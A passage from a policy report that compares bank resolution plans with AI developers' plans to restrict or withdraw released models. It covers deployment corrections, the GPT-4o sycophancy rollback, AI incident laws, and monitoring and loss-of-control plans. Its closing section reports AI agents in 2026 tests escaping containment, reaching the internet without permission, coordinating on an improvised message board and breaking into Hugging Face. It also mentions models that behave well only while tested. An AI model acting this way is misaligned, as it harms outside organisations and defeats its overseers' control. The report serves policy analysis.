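| Thursday 9 | The run grew. The FDIC learned that the bank might fail, and one of the two divisions that share the work on large failures saw SVB's plan for the first time |
| Friday 10 | California's regulator closed SVB. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank |
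| Sunday 12 | New York's regulator closed Signature Bank. The government promised to protect every depositor at both banks, and the Federal Reserve offered emergency loans to the whole banking sector |
| Monday 13 | The FDIC moved all of SVB's deposits to a bridge bank, and customers could use their money again |
| Sunday 26 | First Citizens, a bank in North Carolina, agreed to buy nearly all the deposits and the loans |

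SVB had $209.0 billion in assets and $175.4 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, according to an FDIC announcement republished by Compliance Alliance. On the Friday SVB failed, the FDIC gave customers with more than $250,000 a phone number to call. By Sunday, its board had voted unanimously to recommend the systemic risk exception, which lifts the requirement that the FDIC resolve a failed bank by the cheapest method. The FDIC's chairman sent the recommendation to the Treasury Secretary in a letter (Gruenberg, 2023). The FDIC argued that depositors were leaving at unprecedented speed and that the economy needed confidence in its banks. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $20 billion.

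Gould guesses that neither the FDIC nor SVB had planned to protect only insured deposits on Friday and then all deposits on Sunday. He is probably right, although the bank ended up with a single buyer, which was one of the options in its plan. The plan would have been more useful if it had listed possible buyers.

### Credit Suisse

Regulators had designed resolution planning mainly for global systemically important banks like Credit Suisse. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, planned a single-point-of-entry bail-in. A year before the collapse, it called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement", though some work on valuation and restructuring remained.

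Credit Suisse had long been in difficulty and came under extreme liquidity stress in October 2022 and again in March 2023, just after SVB failed. On Sunday, March 19, the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take it over. They used emergency decrees to let the Swiss National Bank lend to both banks, and did not let Credit Suisse's shareholders vote on the takeover.

Zhang puts the central bank's liquidity support at $108 billion. The government also promised to cover about $10 billion of losses on Credit Suisse's assets, in an agreement it signed with UBS that June. The Financial Stability Board describes this as a second-loss guarantee, which means UBS had to bear the first losses.

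PwC's *FSB-Bericht zum Ausfall von Banken im Jahr 2023* describes how the takeover treated investors differently than the planned bail-in would have. Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds are debt that a bank can write off when it is in serious trouble.

| | Planned bail-in | Takeover by UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Kept some value |
| AT1 bondholders | Lose everything | Lost everything, about $17 billion |
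| Holders of bail-in bonds | Become the new shareholders | Kept their bonds |
| Owner afterwards | The former bondholders | UBS |

Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said that winding up a global bank like Credit Suisse was legally possible, but that in practice "the economic damage would be considerable" (BusinessLIVE, *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes*, 2023). Officials also feared that losses for shareholders and bondholders would spread to other markets, doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own, and were unsure about the mechanics of the bail-in. A rehearsal could have reduced only the uncertainty about the mechanics.

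### Can a plan for one bank stop a panic?

Zhang gives two reasons why regulators set the plans aside. The first is that living wills and Title II deal with one firm at a time, while a panic threatens every firm. He argues that governments have ended panics by reassuring everyone at once. In 1933 the United States closed every bank, examined them before letting them reopen, and created deposit insurance. In 2008 the Federal Reserve had more success lending to whole markets than rescuing individual firms. In 2023 it announced a programme of one-year loans to banks, against collateral, on the same day as the guarantee for SVB's depositors.

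SVB's failure fits this argument well. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of bonds at every bank. FDIC minutes (2023) show that on March 12 the board was already preparing for the possible closure of both First Republic and Signature. Even a perfect sale of SVB would not have shown First Republic's depositors that their money was safe.

But SVB's failure might have frightened fewer people if the bank had owed enough loss-absorbing debt. The failure cost $20 billion, roughly 10% of the bank's assets, so debt of that size could have covered it. Fernando Restoy, who chairs the Financial Stability Institute, argues in *Post-turmoil bank failure management* (2024) that every bank whose failure could hurt the financial system should have a resolution plan, with a minimum amount of loss-absorbing resources.

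Zhang's first argument doesn't explain the Credit Suisse case, because he describes the bank's problems as its own. But FINMA preferred the takeover partly because markets were volatile after the American bank failures, so fear in the wider market can affect how authorities handle a bank even when its problems are its own.

There is better evidence that these regimes can handle a bank that fails alone. *2023 Bank Failures*, a review by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), mentions several cases since 2008 in which resolution protected depositors and financial stability. *What needs to be done to improve the efficiency of the resolution* (2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, makes a similar assessment of the euro area's framework.

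### Too scared to use the plan

Zhang's second argument is that officials won't try an untested tool when a mistake would be most expensive. Suppose a bailout would certainly cost $20 billion. A wind-down would cost the public nothing if it worked, but would do $1 trillion of damage to the economy if it failed. To minimize expected cost, officials should choose the bailout unless the wind-down has less than a 2% chance of failing. Nobody can show that a procedure is this reliable when no one has used it on a bank of that size.

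This example leaves out the harm of leading banks to expect a rescue. But that harm comes later, and the pressure to prevent immediate damage is intense. On March 9 and 10, 2023, the investors Bill Ackman and David Sacks publicly demanded that the government step in at SVB.

SVB is weaker evidence for this argument than Zhang suggests. He calls its failure a perfect opportunity to use Title I, with Title II in reserve. But Title II excludes insured banks, as he says elsewhere in the article, and SVB was below the general $250 billion threshold for Title I plans. The FDIC did use its powers over the bank. It took SVB into receivership, set up a bridge bank and found a buyer. But the government gave up the cheapest-method rule and the threat that uninsured depositors might lose money.

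Credit Suisse is much stronger evidence. Swiss officials had a plan that the regulator had called ready, and they had the legal power to use it, but they still preferred a merger.

Zhang proposes practising on smaller banks. He wants Congress to lower the $250 billion threshold to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies, compared with 34 at $100 billion. He would not go below $10 billion, because the FDIC already resolves banks that small without special treatment. It has done so 373 times since 2010 without convincing people that it would let a giant bank fail.

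The same calculation shows why starting smaller could help. If a bailout would cost $2 billion and a failed wind-down would do $10 billion of damage, the wind-down is worth trying as long as its chance of failure is below 20%. Each success would also give officials more confidence for the next one. Zhang compares this with emergency lending by the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six programmes during the financial crisis but two months to set up thirteen during the pandemic.

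The remedy wouldn't provide regular practice, because mid-sized banks don't fail often enough. In 2021 and 2022, no American bank of any size failed. Title II also requires a threat to financial stability, which would be hard to claim about a $25 billion bank. Congress would therefore have to change that condition as well as the threshold, and Zhang thinks it is unlikely to change even the threshold. Switzerland can't use the remedy because UBS is its only remaining large bank.

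Still, starting with a smaller case is a good idea and could work outside banking. An AI developer could practise withdrawing a model with few users before it has to withdraw one that millions depend on.

### What the preparation was worth

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) was more positive about the plans than Zhang. Its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) called the failures the first real test of the international framework on a larger scale and concluded that the framework was sound. In a passage quoted in Starling Insights' *FSB Reports on Credit Suisse Rescue* (2023), the FSB said planning had given the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative to the solution that they deemed preferable". According to PwC's summary of the review, the authorities would have carried out the bail-in if the merger deal had fallen through that day.

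A fallback like the bail-in is valuable even if nobody uses it, because without one the Swiss government would have had to accept whatever UBS asked for. But it doesn't seem to have given the government much bargaining power. According to Zhang, UBS was reluctant and got cash, a guarantee and protection from some of Credit Suisse's legal problems, and the government waived competition law. UBS may have guessed that officials didn't want to use the bail-in. The FSB helped create the resolution framework, so it has a reason to defend it, and nobody can check whether the bail-in would have worked.

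In *FSB review of 2023 bank failures assesses implications* (2023), the Financial Stability Board did find gaps. It said that a resolution needs a temporary public source of cash and that banks must be ready to draw on it. It also wanted regulators to explore whether more banks should have plans and loss-absorbing debt.

In the United States, three banks failed with plans at different stages, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General.

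| Bank | Assets | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | $209 billion | First version, review unfinished | Systemic risk exception; sale agreed after 16 days |
| Signature | $110.4 billion | None, because the first was due in June 2023 | Systemic risk exception; sale agreed after 8 days |
| First Republic | $229.1 billion | Third version, review unfinished | No exception; sold the same day |

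First Republic had the most mature plan and the smoothest resolution, but Signature, which had no plan, found a buyer sooner than SVB. The comparison does not show how much the plans mattered, because Signature was much smaller than SVB and the FDIC had weeks to prepare for First Republic.

FDIC staff said SVB was harder to resolve because its plan was immature. One official had trouble understanding how the bank was connected to its parent company. Staff who hadn't seen the planning documents for SVB and Signature knew too little about the banks' employees, technology and operations.

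General preparation helped more than preparation for a specific bank. The FDIC had ready-made documents for opening bridge banks, and its quick offer of retention packages to thousands of employees helped keep those banks running.

### The case for cutting back

In November 2018 the FDIC suspended plan filings under its own rule while it considered changes, and in January 2021 it resumed them for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The inspector general estimates that without the suspension, SVB and First Republic would probably have filed in 2019 and Signature in 2021. Instead, a short-staffed division received 21 plans on the same day in December 2022.

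In *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*, Edgens suggests instead that the FDIC hadn't finished its reviews because it had collected too much information. Edgens works for the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. Shorter plans would have been quicker to read, but if the filings had begun in 2019, the FDIC could have reviewed SVB's plan and asked for a better one before the bank failed.

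Gould made the most complete case against the plans in January 2026. Besides his complaints about unwieldy plans and unfair reviews, he questioned whether the FDIC had legal authority for its separate rule, since Congress never explicitly required the plans under that rule. He also thinks the FDIC is handing its own job to the banks. A bankrupt company's managers help to reorganise it, so it makes sense for them to plan for that. But when an insured bank fails, the FDIC takes over, and he would rather it spent its money on improving its ability to run an auction. He would keep the holding-company plans that Congress requires, but have companies file them only every five to ten years.

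Gould's point about cost is serious. Zhang cites government auditors' figures showing that, in the early years, companies spent between 55,000 and about 1 million working hours a year on their plans, at a cost of $500,000 to $105 million each. The inspector general's findings also support Gould's view that the FDIC needed to improve its own readiness.

He is less convincing when he suggests planning may have made the FDIC worse at resolving banks. He cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolutions have cost at least an extra $45 billion over fifteen years. But the increase began with the financial crisis, before banks filed any plans, and most of the banks that failed were far too small to be required to file one. Planning could have raised the cost of those failures only indirectly, by taking up the FDIC's time.

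### The OCC's repeal

Gould's agency, the OCC, then repealed its recovery plan guidelines, effective May 1, 2026. In the Federal Register (2026), the OCC called much of this planning "scenario-dependent or otherwise conjectural" and therefore likely to be of little use under stress. It argued that writing the plans distracted banks from serious financial risks, and that managers should be free to respond to the facts of a crisis. Banks may still write recovery plans, but the OCC will no longer examine them.

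The OCC received eight comments on removing the guidelines. Supporters said the guidelines duplicated other risk management. Opponents said that a bank without a plan might panic and make poor decisions, and that planning helps each part of a bank learn its role. Several commenters cited the 2023 failures as a reason to keep or strengthen the guidelines. Two said the OCC had not provided enough data, and one of them asked for evidence that the plans were conjectural. The OCC replied that it had relied on its supervisors' observations and on expert judgement.

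This reply is weak because outsiders can't check what the supervisors observed. The 2023 failures don't settle the question for either side, because the OCC's guidelines didn't apply to any of the three banks. All three had state charters, while the guidelines covered federally chartered banks, and at the time only those with at least $250 billion in assets.

The OCC's main argument would also count against contingency funding plans. The OCC still expects every bank to have a formal one that considers a range of stress scenarios and possible sources of cash. If that plan is worth having even though it depends on scenarios, the OCC needs a better reason to dismiss a plan for raising capital.

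### From narratives to data

On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board approved a proposal to keep its rule but ask for different information. Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* that the agency's chairman, Travis Hill, wants rapid access to operational data instead of long narratives. The law firm Freshfields summarizes the proposal in *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026).

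| | Rule adopted in 2024 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | 48, with $50 billion or more | 32, with $100 billion or more |
| Main content | A failure scenario, a strategy and a valuation, along with operational information | A map of computer systems, details of deposits and derivatives, and a list of key staff who also work for affiliates |
| Checks | The FDIC judges whether the plan is credible and tests the bank's capabilities | The FDIC asks specific questions about the information |
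| Board approval | Required | Not required |
| Public summary | Required | Not required |

To encourage banks to prepare, a companion proposal would offer large banks two discounts on their deposit insurance premiums. A bank would get 0.5 basis points off for passing a voluntary test of its online data room for buyers, and another 0.5 off for giving the FDIC access to certain data. Each discount would be worth $10 million a year to a bank that pays premiums on $200 billion. The FDIC expects the main proposal to save banks about $67.8 million in total.

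More data would address some of what went wrong in 2023, when FDIC staff knew too little about the banks' systems and employees. Dropping the compulsory tests is harder to defend, because a bank may not know its records are unreliable until it has to produce them quickly, and the banks with the worst records are the least likely to volunteer. The discount would work better as a reward for doing well on a test that every large bank has to take.

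Critics disagree about whether the proposal goes too far. Gould voted for it but wanted more cuts (Seay, 2026). By contrast, Bautzer (2026) argues in *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea* that banking crises are avoidable even though bank failures are inevitable.

Comments on the proposal were due by August 31. It still appeared to be pending on October 1, when *How to ensure the next Credit Suisse fails ‘well’* (Bautzer, 2026) described regulators as planning changes. The FDIC has meanwhile excused all banks from the filings due in October 2026 and in 2027. As in 2018, it is taking the risk that a bank will fail during the gap, when the FDIC has only old information about it.

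### Documents, data and commitments

The written strategies were the least useful part of the plans in 2023, because the right choice depended on things their writers couldn't have known, such as which other banks would be in trouble that weekend and whether a rival would make an offer. A strategy can still be a fallback, as it was in Switzerland, but only if the authorities are able and willing to carry it out.

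Data and capabilities are useful in more situations than a particular strategy is. A buyer, a bridge bank and an authority carrying out a bail-in all need to know what the bank owes, which systems it runs on and who operates them. The German regulator BaFin considers the ability to produce such data at short notice one of the key ingredients of a successful resolution. The OCC's complaint about conjecture therefore applies much more to a strategy than to an accurate list of deposits.

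The plans were weak commitments because neither obliged the authorities to follow it. Even a law may not be enough to bind them. Since 2016, EU law has barred bailouts unless investors first absorb losses equal to 8% of the troubled bank's balance sheet. Dewatripont (2024) writes that authorities had never applied this rule and had found loopholes instead, out of legitimate fears about financial stability.

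A commitment is more likely to hold if keeping it does less damage than breaking it. Loss-absorbing debt can reduce the damage from keeping it, but a bank has to issue this debt well before a crisis, since few investors will buy it once a run has started.

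## What plans exist for AI models that prove dangerous after release?

AI developers can restrict or withdraw a released model within about a day if nobody else has a copy, but they have published very little about when and how they would do it. Researchers proposed detailed plans in 2023. California now requires the largest developers to describe how they would respond to a serious incident, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a developer to assume that its safeguards have failed and work out the consequences, as a bank must do in a living will.

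### How a developer can change a model people already use

Most people use frontier models over the internet. An app sends the user's question to a data centre, where computers run the model and send back an answer. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay on servers owned by the developer or a cloud company working with it. Other software sits between the user and the weights. An account system checks who is asking and how often, a system prompt adds standing instructions to every conversation, and smaller models called classifiers may block a dangerous question or answer. The developer can change any of these layers, or replace the weights with an older set, and every user then gets the changed version, whereas a car maker with a faulty brake has to persuade each owner to bring the car in.

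The developer loses this control once someone else has the weights, because that person can run the model without the account checks and filters.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains how a developer could use its control in an emergency. The paper, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, assumes that tests before release will miss some dangers. Users may build tools around a model that make it much more capable than it was in the tests. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Developers also keep updating their models, and an update may get less testing than the original.

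### From blocking one user to shutting down

A deployment correction is an action that restricts, changes or withdraws an AI model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues divide these actions into five groups. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a developer that has built the necessary tools in advance.

| Correction | Examples | Speed | Cost to users | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
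| Restrict users | Block accounts that misuse the model, or admit only approved customers | Minutes, once the developer knows whom to block | Small if it blocks a few accounts, severe if it admits only approved customers | Blocked users can open new accounts or use another company's app |
| Limit access | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Minutes | Heavy users and automated agents slow down or stop | One dangerous answer can still get through |
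| Restrict capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop customers from retraining it | Minutes to switch off a feature, days or weeks to retrain the model | Filters block some harmless requests, and applications lose features | Users find ways around the filters |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools | Minutes to cut off tools, much longer to find customers who break a ban | Customers in the banned fields need a replacement | The developer often can't see what a customer uses the model for |
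| Shut down | Withdraw the model and perhaps older versions, turn off the computers, or delete the model | Minutes to turn it off, about a day to move everyone smoothly to an older version | Every application built on the model may stop working | Stolen copies, and harm already done |

The right correction depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a developer cuts each account's limit from 100 prompts an hour to 10. A propaganda campaign that needs 10,000 posts a day, at one post per prompt, would then need 42 accounts instead of five, making it more expensive and easier to spot. But someone who needs 20 prompts to get instructions for a weapon would wait two hours instead of 12 minutes. A filter on the answers would be more useful in that case.

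Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests is slower than filtering, and the effect may not last. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the most common method steers the model away from certain answers without removing its ability to give them. Rephrasing the request could still produce those answers.

Shutdown is the only correction that deals with a danger the developer doesn't understand, but it does more damage as more people depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of applications rely on. Some customers would switch to a competitor, and in fields such as emergency services an interruption could kill people.

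They therefore want developers and customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should require these fallbacks, and a separate clause should protect the developer when it has to restrict the service. A hospital that has kept a manual procedure can manage without its AI model for a week, but if it has laid off the people who knew the procedure, the developer will find it much harder to shut the model down.

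A narrow correction can also fail in the middle of an incident. In one hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections*, attackers use another company's leaked model to write prompts that get past a developer's filters faster than the developer can fix the filters. The developer first blocks the accounts it catches. It then considers limiting the service to approved customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and holds emergency meetings with other companies to find out whether their models have the same weakness, in which case customers couldn't simply move to a competitor.

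### From a warning to a decision

The framework has four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from the way companies respond to cyberattacks.

In the first stage, preparation, the developer lists the ways its model could cause a catastrophe and sets a threshold for each. It also writes a response plan that names who does what, and trains those people to use it. *Deployment corrections* gives the example of a model that makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skill to design. Such evidence leads to an emergency meeting. The developer then limits the model to customers who need it for safety reasons and gives everyone else the previous model until it has fixed the problem.

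Monitoring and analysis come next. The developer keeps testing the model after release, scans users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous material, and collects reports from users, journalists and outside researchers. Analysts decide which alarms are real and escalate the serious ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving this work to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems day and night.

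False alarms are a bigger problem for an AI developer than for a bank because there are so many conversations to check. Suppose users have 100 million conversations with a model each day, and ten of them are dangerous. A classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations. That produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. The developer can block each flagged answer automatically, but it can't call an emergency meeting for each one.

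Mistakenly blocking one answer does little harm, unlike mistakenly selling a bank's subsidiary. *Deployment corrections* therefore recommends automatic responses when people would be too slow, and human judgement when the situation is unfamiliar or a decision needs careful thought. A filter has to act before the user sees the answer, because nobody can take back a weapon design afterwards.

In the third stage, execution, the developer alerts the government and other companies where necessary, works out how serious the incident is, applies the correction and moves customers to their fallbacks. In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, the developer repairs the model, tests it, restores the service and looks for the cause. In another hypothetical case, a company reintroduces a limit on prompts per hour after criminals and political groups misuse its model, and keeps the limit for several months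 while it improves its tracking of users.

O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend who should have the authority to shut down a model, but they describe arrangements from other industries. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to stop it. Amazon's customer service agents can similarly withdraw a product that buyers report as defective. In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, companies paused when a participant fell ill, and independent advisers and regulators reviewed the case before the trial could restart. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

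Requiring outside approval makes it harder for a company to resume a release too early, but it also gives the company a reason not to stop. A developer that expected to wait months for permission might hesitate to withdraw a model on weak evidence, which is often all that is available early on. Letting the developer end a short pause itself, and requiring outside review only if it finds a serious fault and still wants to resume, would reduce this problem.

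### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI carried out a deployment correction in April 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model flattered them excessively and supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the behaviour raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional dependence.

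| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, April 25 | OpenAI finished releasing the update |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its system prompt late that night to reduce the effect |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the old version back by morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day |
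| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI published a detailed account of what had gone wrong |

The new version had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that OpenAI had given too much weight to immediate approval, which people tend to give when a model agrees with them.

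OpenAI's indicators were therefore bad. The ratings were supposed to measure quality, but they rose when the model became more sycophantic. The testers' doubts were the better warning, and a rule like the "expert call" that the ECB recommends to banks might have led OpenAI to delay the release.

The correction itself went well. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which it could do quickly, and then replaced the model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The 2023 list of corrections doesn't include editing the system prompt, but it is a useful first step when a developer can describe the fault in words. It would be much less reliable against a user deliberately trying to get around the instructions.

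Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when test scores were good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions first, and announce even small updates. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second explanation to a good report on a service outage. He had criticised the first as thin. The second was more useful to other developers, who could use it to check whether their own training had the same fault.

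The rollback was an easy case because OpenAI had a recent version to go back to, many users wanted that version back, and nobody was trying to keep the faulty model running. The choice would have been much harder if the previous version had also been dangerous, or if customers had built products around an ability that only the new one had. The rollback is good evidence that a developer can replace a very widely used model in about a day, but weak evidence that a developer would do so against its commercial interest.

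### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to "critical safety incidents". These include a death or injury caused by a stolen model or one its developer no longer controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

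New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. All frontier developers must report critical incidents, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that only large ones must publish a framework.

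The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. It also calls for a developer to act if it finds that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, and lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model among the possible measures.

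| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Published in July 2025 |
| Written plan | Public framework that covers the response to critical incidents | Public framework similar to California's | Framework for the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
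| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None in the code, but the AI Act allows fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm.

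Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a developer has no working procedure for withdrawing a model. But a developer that has promised little will easily pass an audit that only checks whether it keeps its own promises.

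None of the laws requires a plan that assumes the safeguards have failed. California's SB 53 comes closest, because developers have to describe their response to critical safety incidents, which usually mean that some safeguard didn't work. But the law doesn't specify a scenario, a set of corrections or a time limit for applying them. Developers don't have to rehearse their response, and no regulator has to approve it.

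An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has no such "kill switch" requirement, as the law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The omission matters because a regulator could test whether a developer can shut down its model, but would find it very hard to check a general description of how the company responds to incidents.

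Incident reports also come later than an EU bank's warnings, which go to its supervisor while the bank may still be healthy. An AI developer in California or New York mostly has to report after someone has been hurt. The GPT-4o update probably didn't qualify as a critical safety incident. Even if it had, a 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI report it well after the rollback. New York's 72-hour deadline would be more useful to officials who need to act during an incident.

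An incident report in New York must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information. The list doesn't include how the developer corrected the problem. After several years of such reports, officials could learn how often models fail but might not learn which responses work.

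The penalties are small, since a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The state laws may also discourage precise promises, because they punish a developer for breaking its own framework. A promise to withdraw a dangerous model within six hours is much easier to break than a promise to "take appropriate measures."

### What developers have published

Many developers had published safety policies before any of these laws took effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies generally set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. They therefore cover what should happen before a release in much more detail than what the developer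 would do if the safeguards failed.

Google DeepMind's framework did mention a response plan. According to a passage quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic's policy provided for taking high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Knowing who would decide is useful, but a bank's board approves its plan before there is any warning, when it has time to ask whether the plan would work.

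The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives July 2025 scores for how well five companies had defined their procedures.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for every key risk | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
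| Procedures for escalating incidents | 75% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 75% |

No company did well on all three. xAI had fairly clear rules for who was responsible for a risk and how incidents would be reported up the company, but almost none for the decision that would follow. Meta had nearly the opposite problem, so an incident could stall at either company. The companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are more useful as a record of the gaps than as a current ranking.

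A later review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, which left them free to do nothing. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several developers also measured a model's risk against what competitors' models could already do, so each company could relax its standards after another had done so. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a developer can't foresee every incident. European banks have flexibility too, but they must record a decision and the reasons for it within a set time.

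The same review found that measures were especially undeveloped for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Developers usually described open research questions instead of actions they would take. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (November 2025) looked for public plans to control models that companies were using internally, and found none for most of the eight companies it covered, including Anthropic and OpenAI. One company reported that it had emergency measures but had not published a plan.

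An internal model may have no customer accounts to block, so a plan for one needs different tools from a plan for a released model. Plans for internal models became more urgent in July 2026, when models escaped from internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other companies, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause development. Anthropic still got the highest overall grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. A company could drop its pledge to pause development while improving its plan to withdraw a released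 model. However, both require it to give up revenue for safety, so its retreat from one is a reason to doubt the other.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards assessed six safety practices at AI developers. Containment plans scored lowest.

### Plans that outsiders haven't seen

Developers may have better plans than they have published. They have good reasons to keep some details private, since an attacker who knew the alarm thresholds could stay just below them. Banks also keep their recovery plans private, and large US banks publish only a summary of their living wills. OpenAI's rollback also shows that a company can act quickly without publishing step-by-step instructions. Low scores in reviews of public documents are therefore weak evidence that a developer has no plan.

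But a bank's supervisor reads the confidential version of its plan and can send it back. The American state laws don't give any official a similar duty to examine an AI developer's response plan. Outsiders can't tell a company with a good secret plan from one with no plan, and that includes customers who need to know how long a fallback would have to last. O'Brien and colleagues expected leading developers to have some ordinary security tools already, but knew of no evidence that these were sufficient for a range of potentially catastrophic scenarios.

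A developer could publish much of the useful information without helping attackers much, including how long its last practice rollback took, which older model it would switch to, and who could order the switch overnight.

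## How did AI developers respond to the incidents of summer 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their cybersecurity tests within a day of realising that something was wrong, but took between a week and three months to realise it. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had targeted outside organisations during such tests. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

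The incidents of summer 2026 were the closest thing so far to a real test of how AI developers recover from a safety failure. OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that customers relied on, so the incidents tested only part of a recovery.

### Three early warnings

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On Saturday, June 27, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a test called ExploitGym. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

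The third warning came on July 5, after the agents overloaded an internal software service. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They rebuilt it and told the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it in May.

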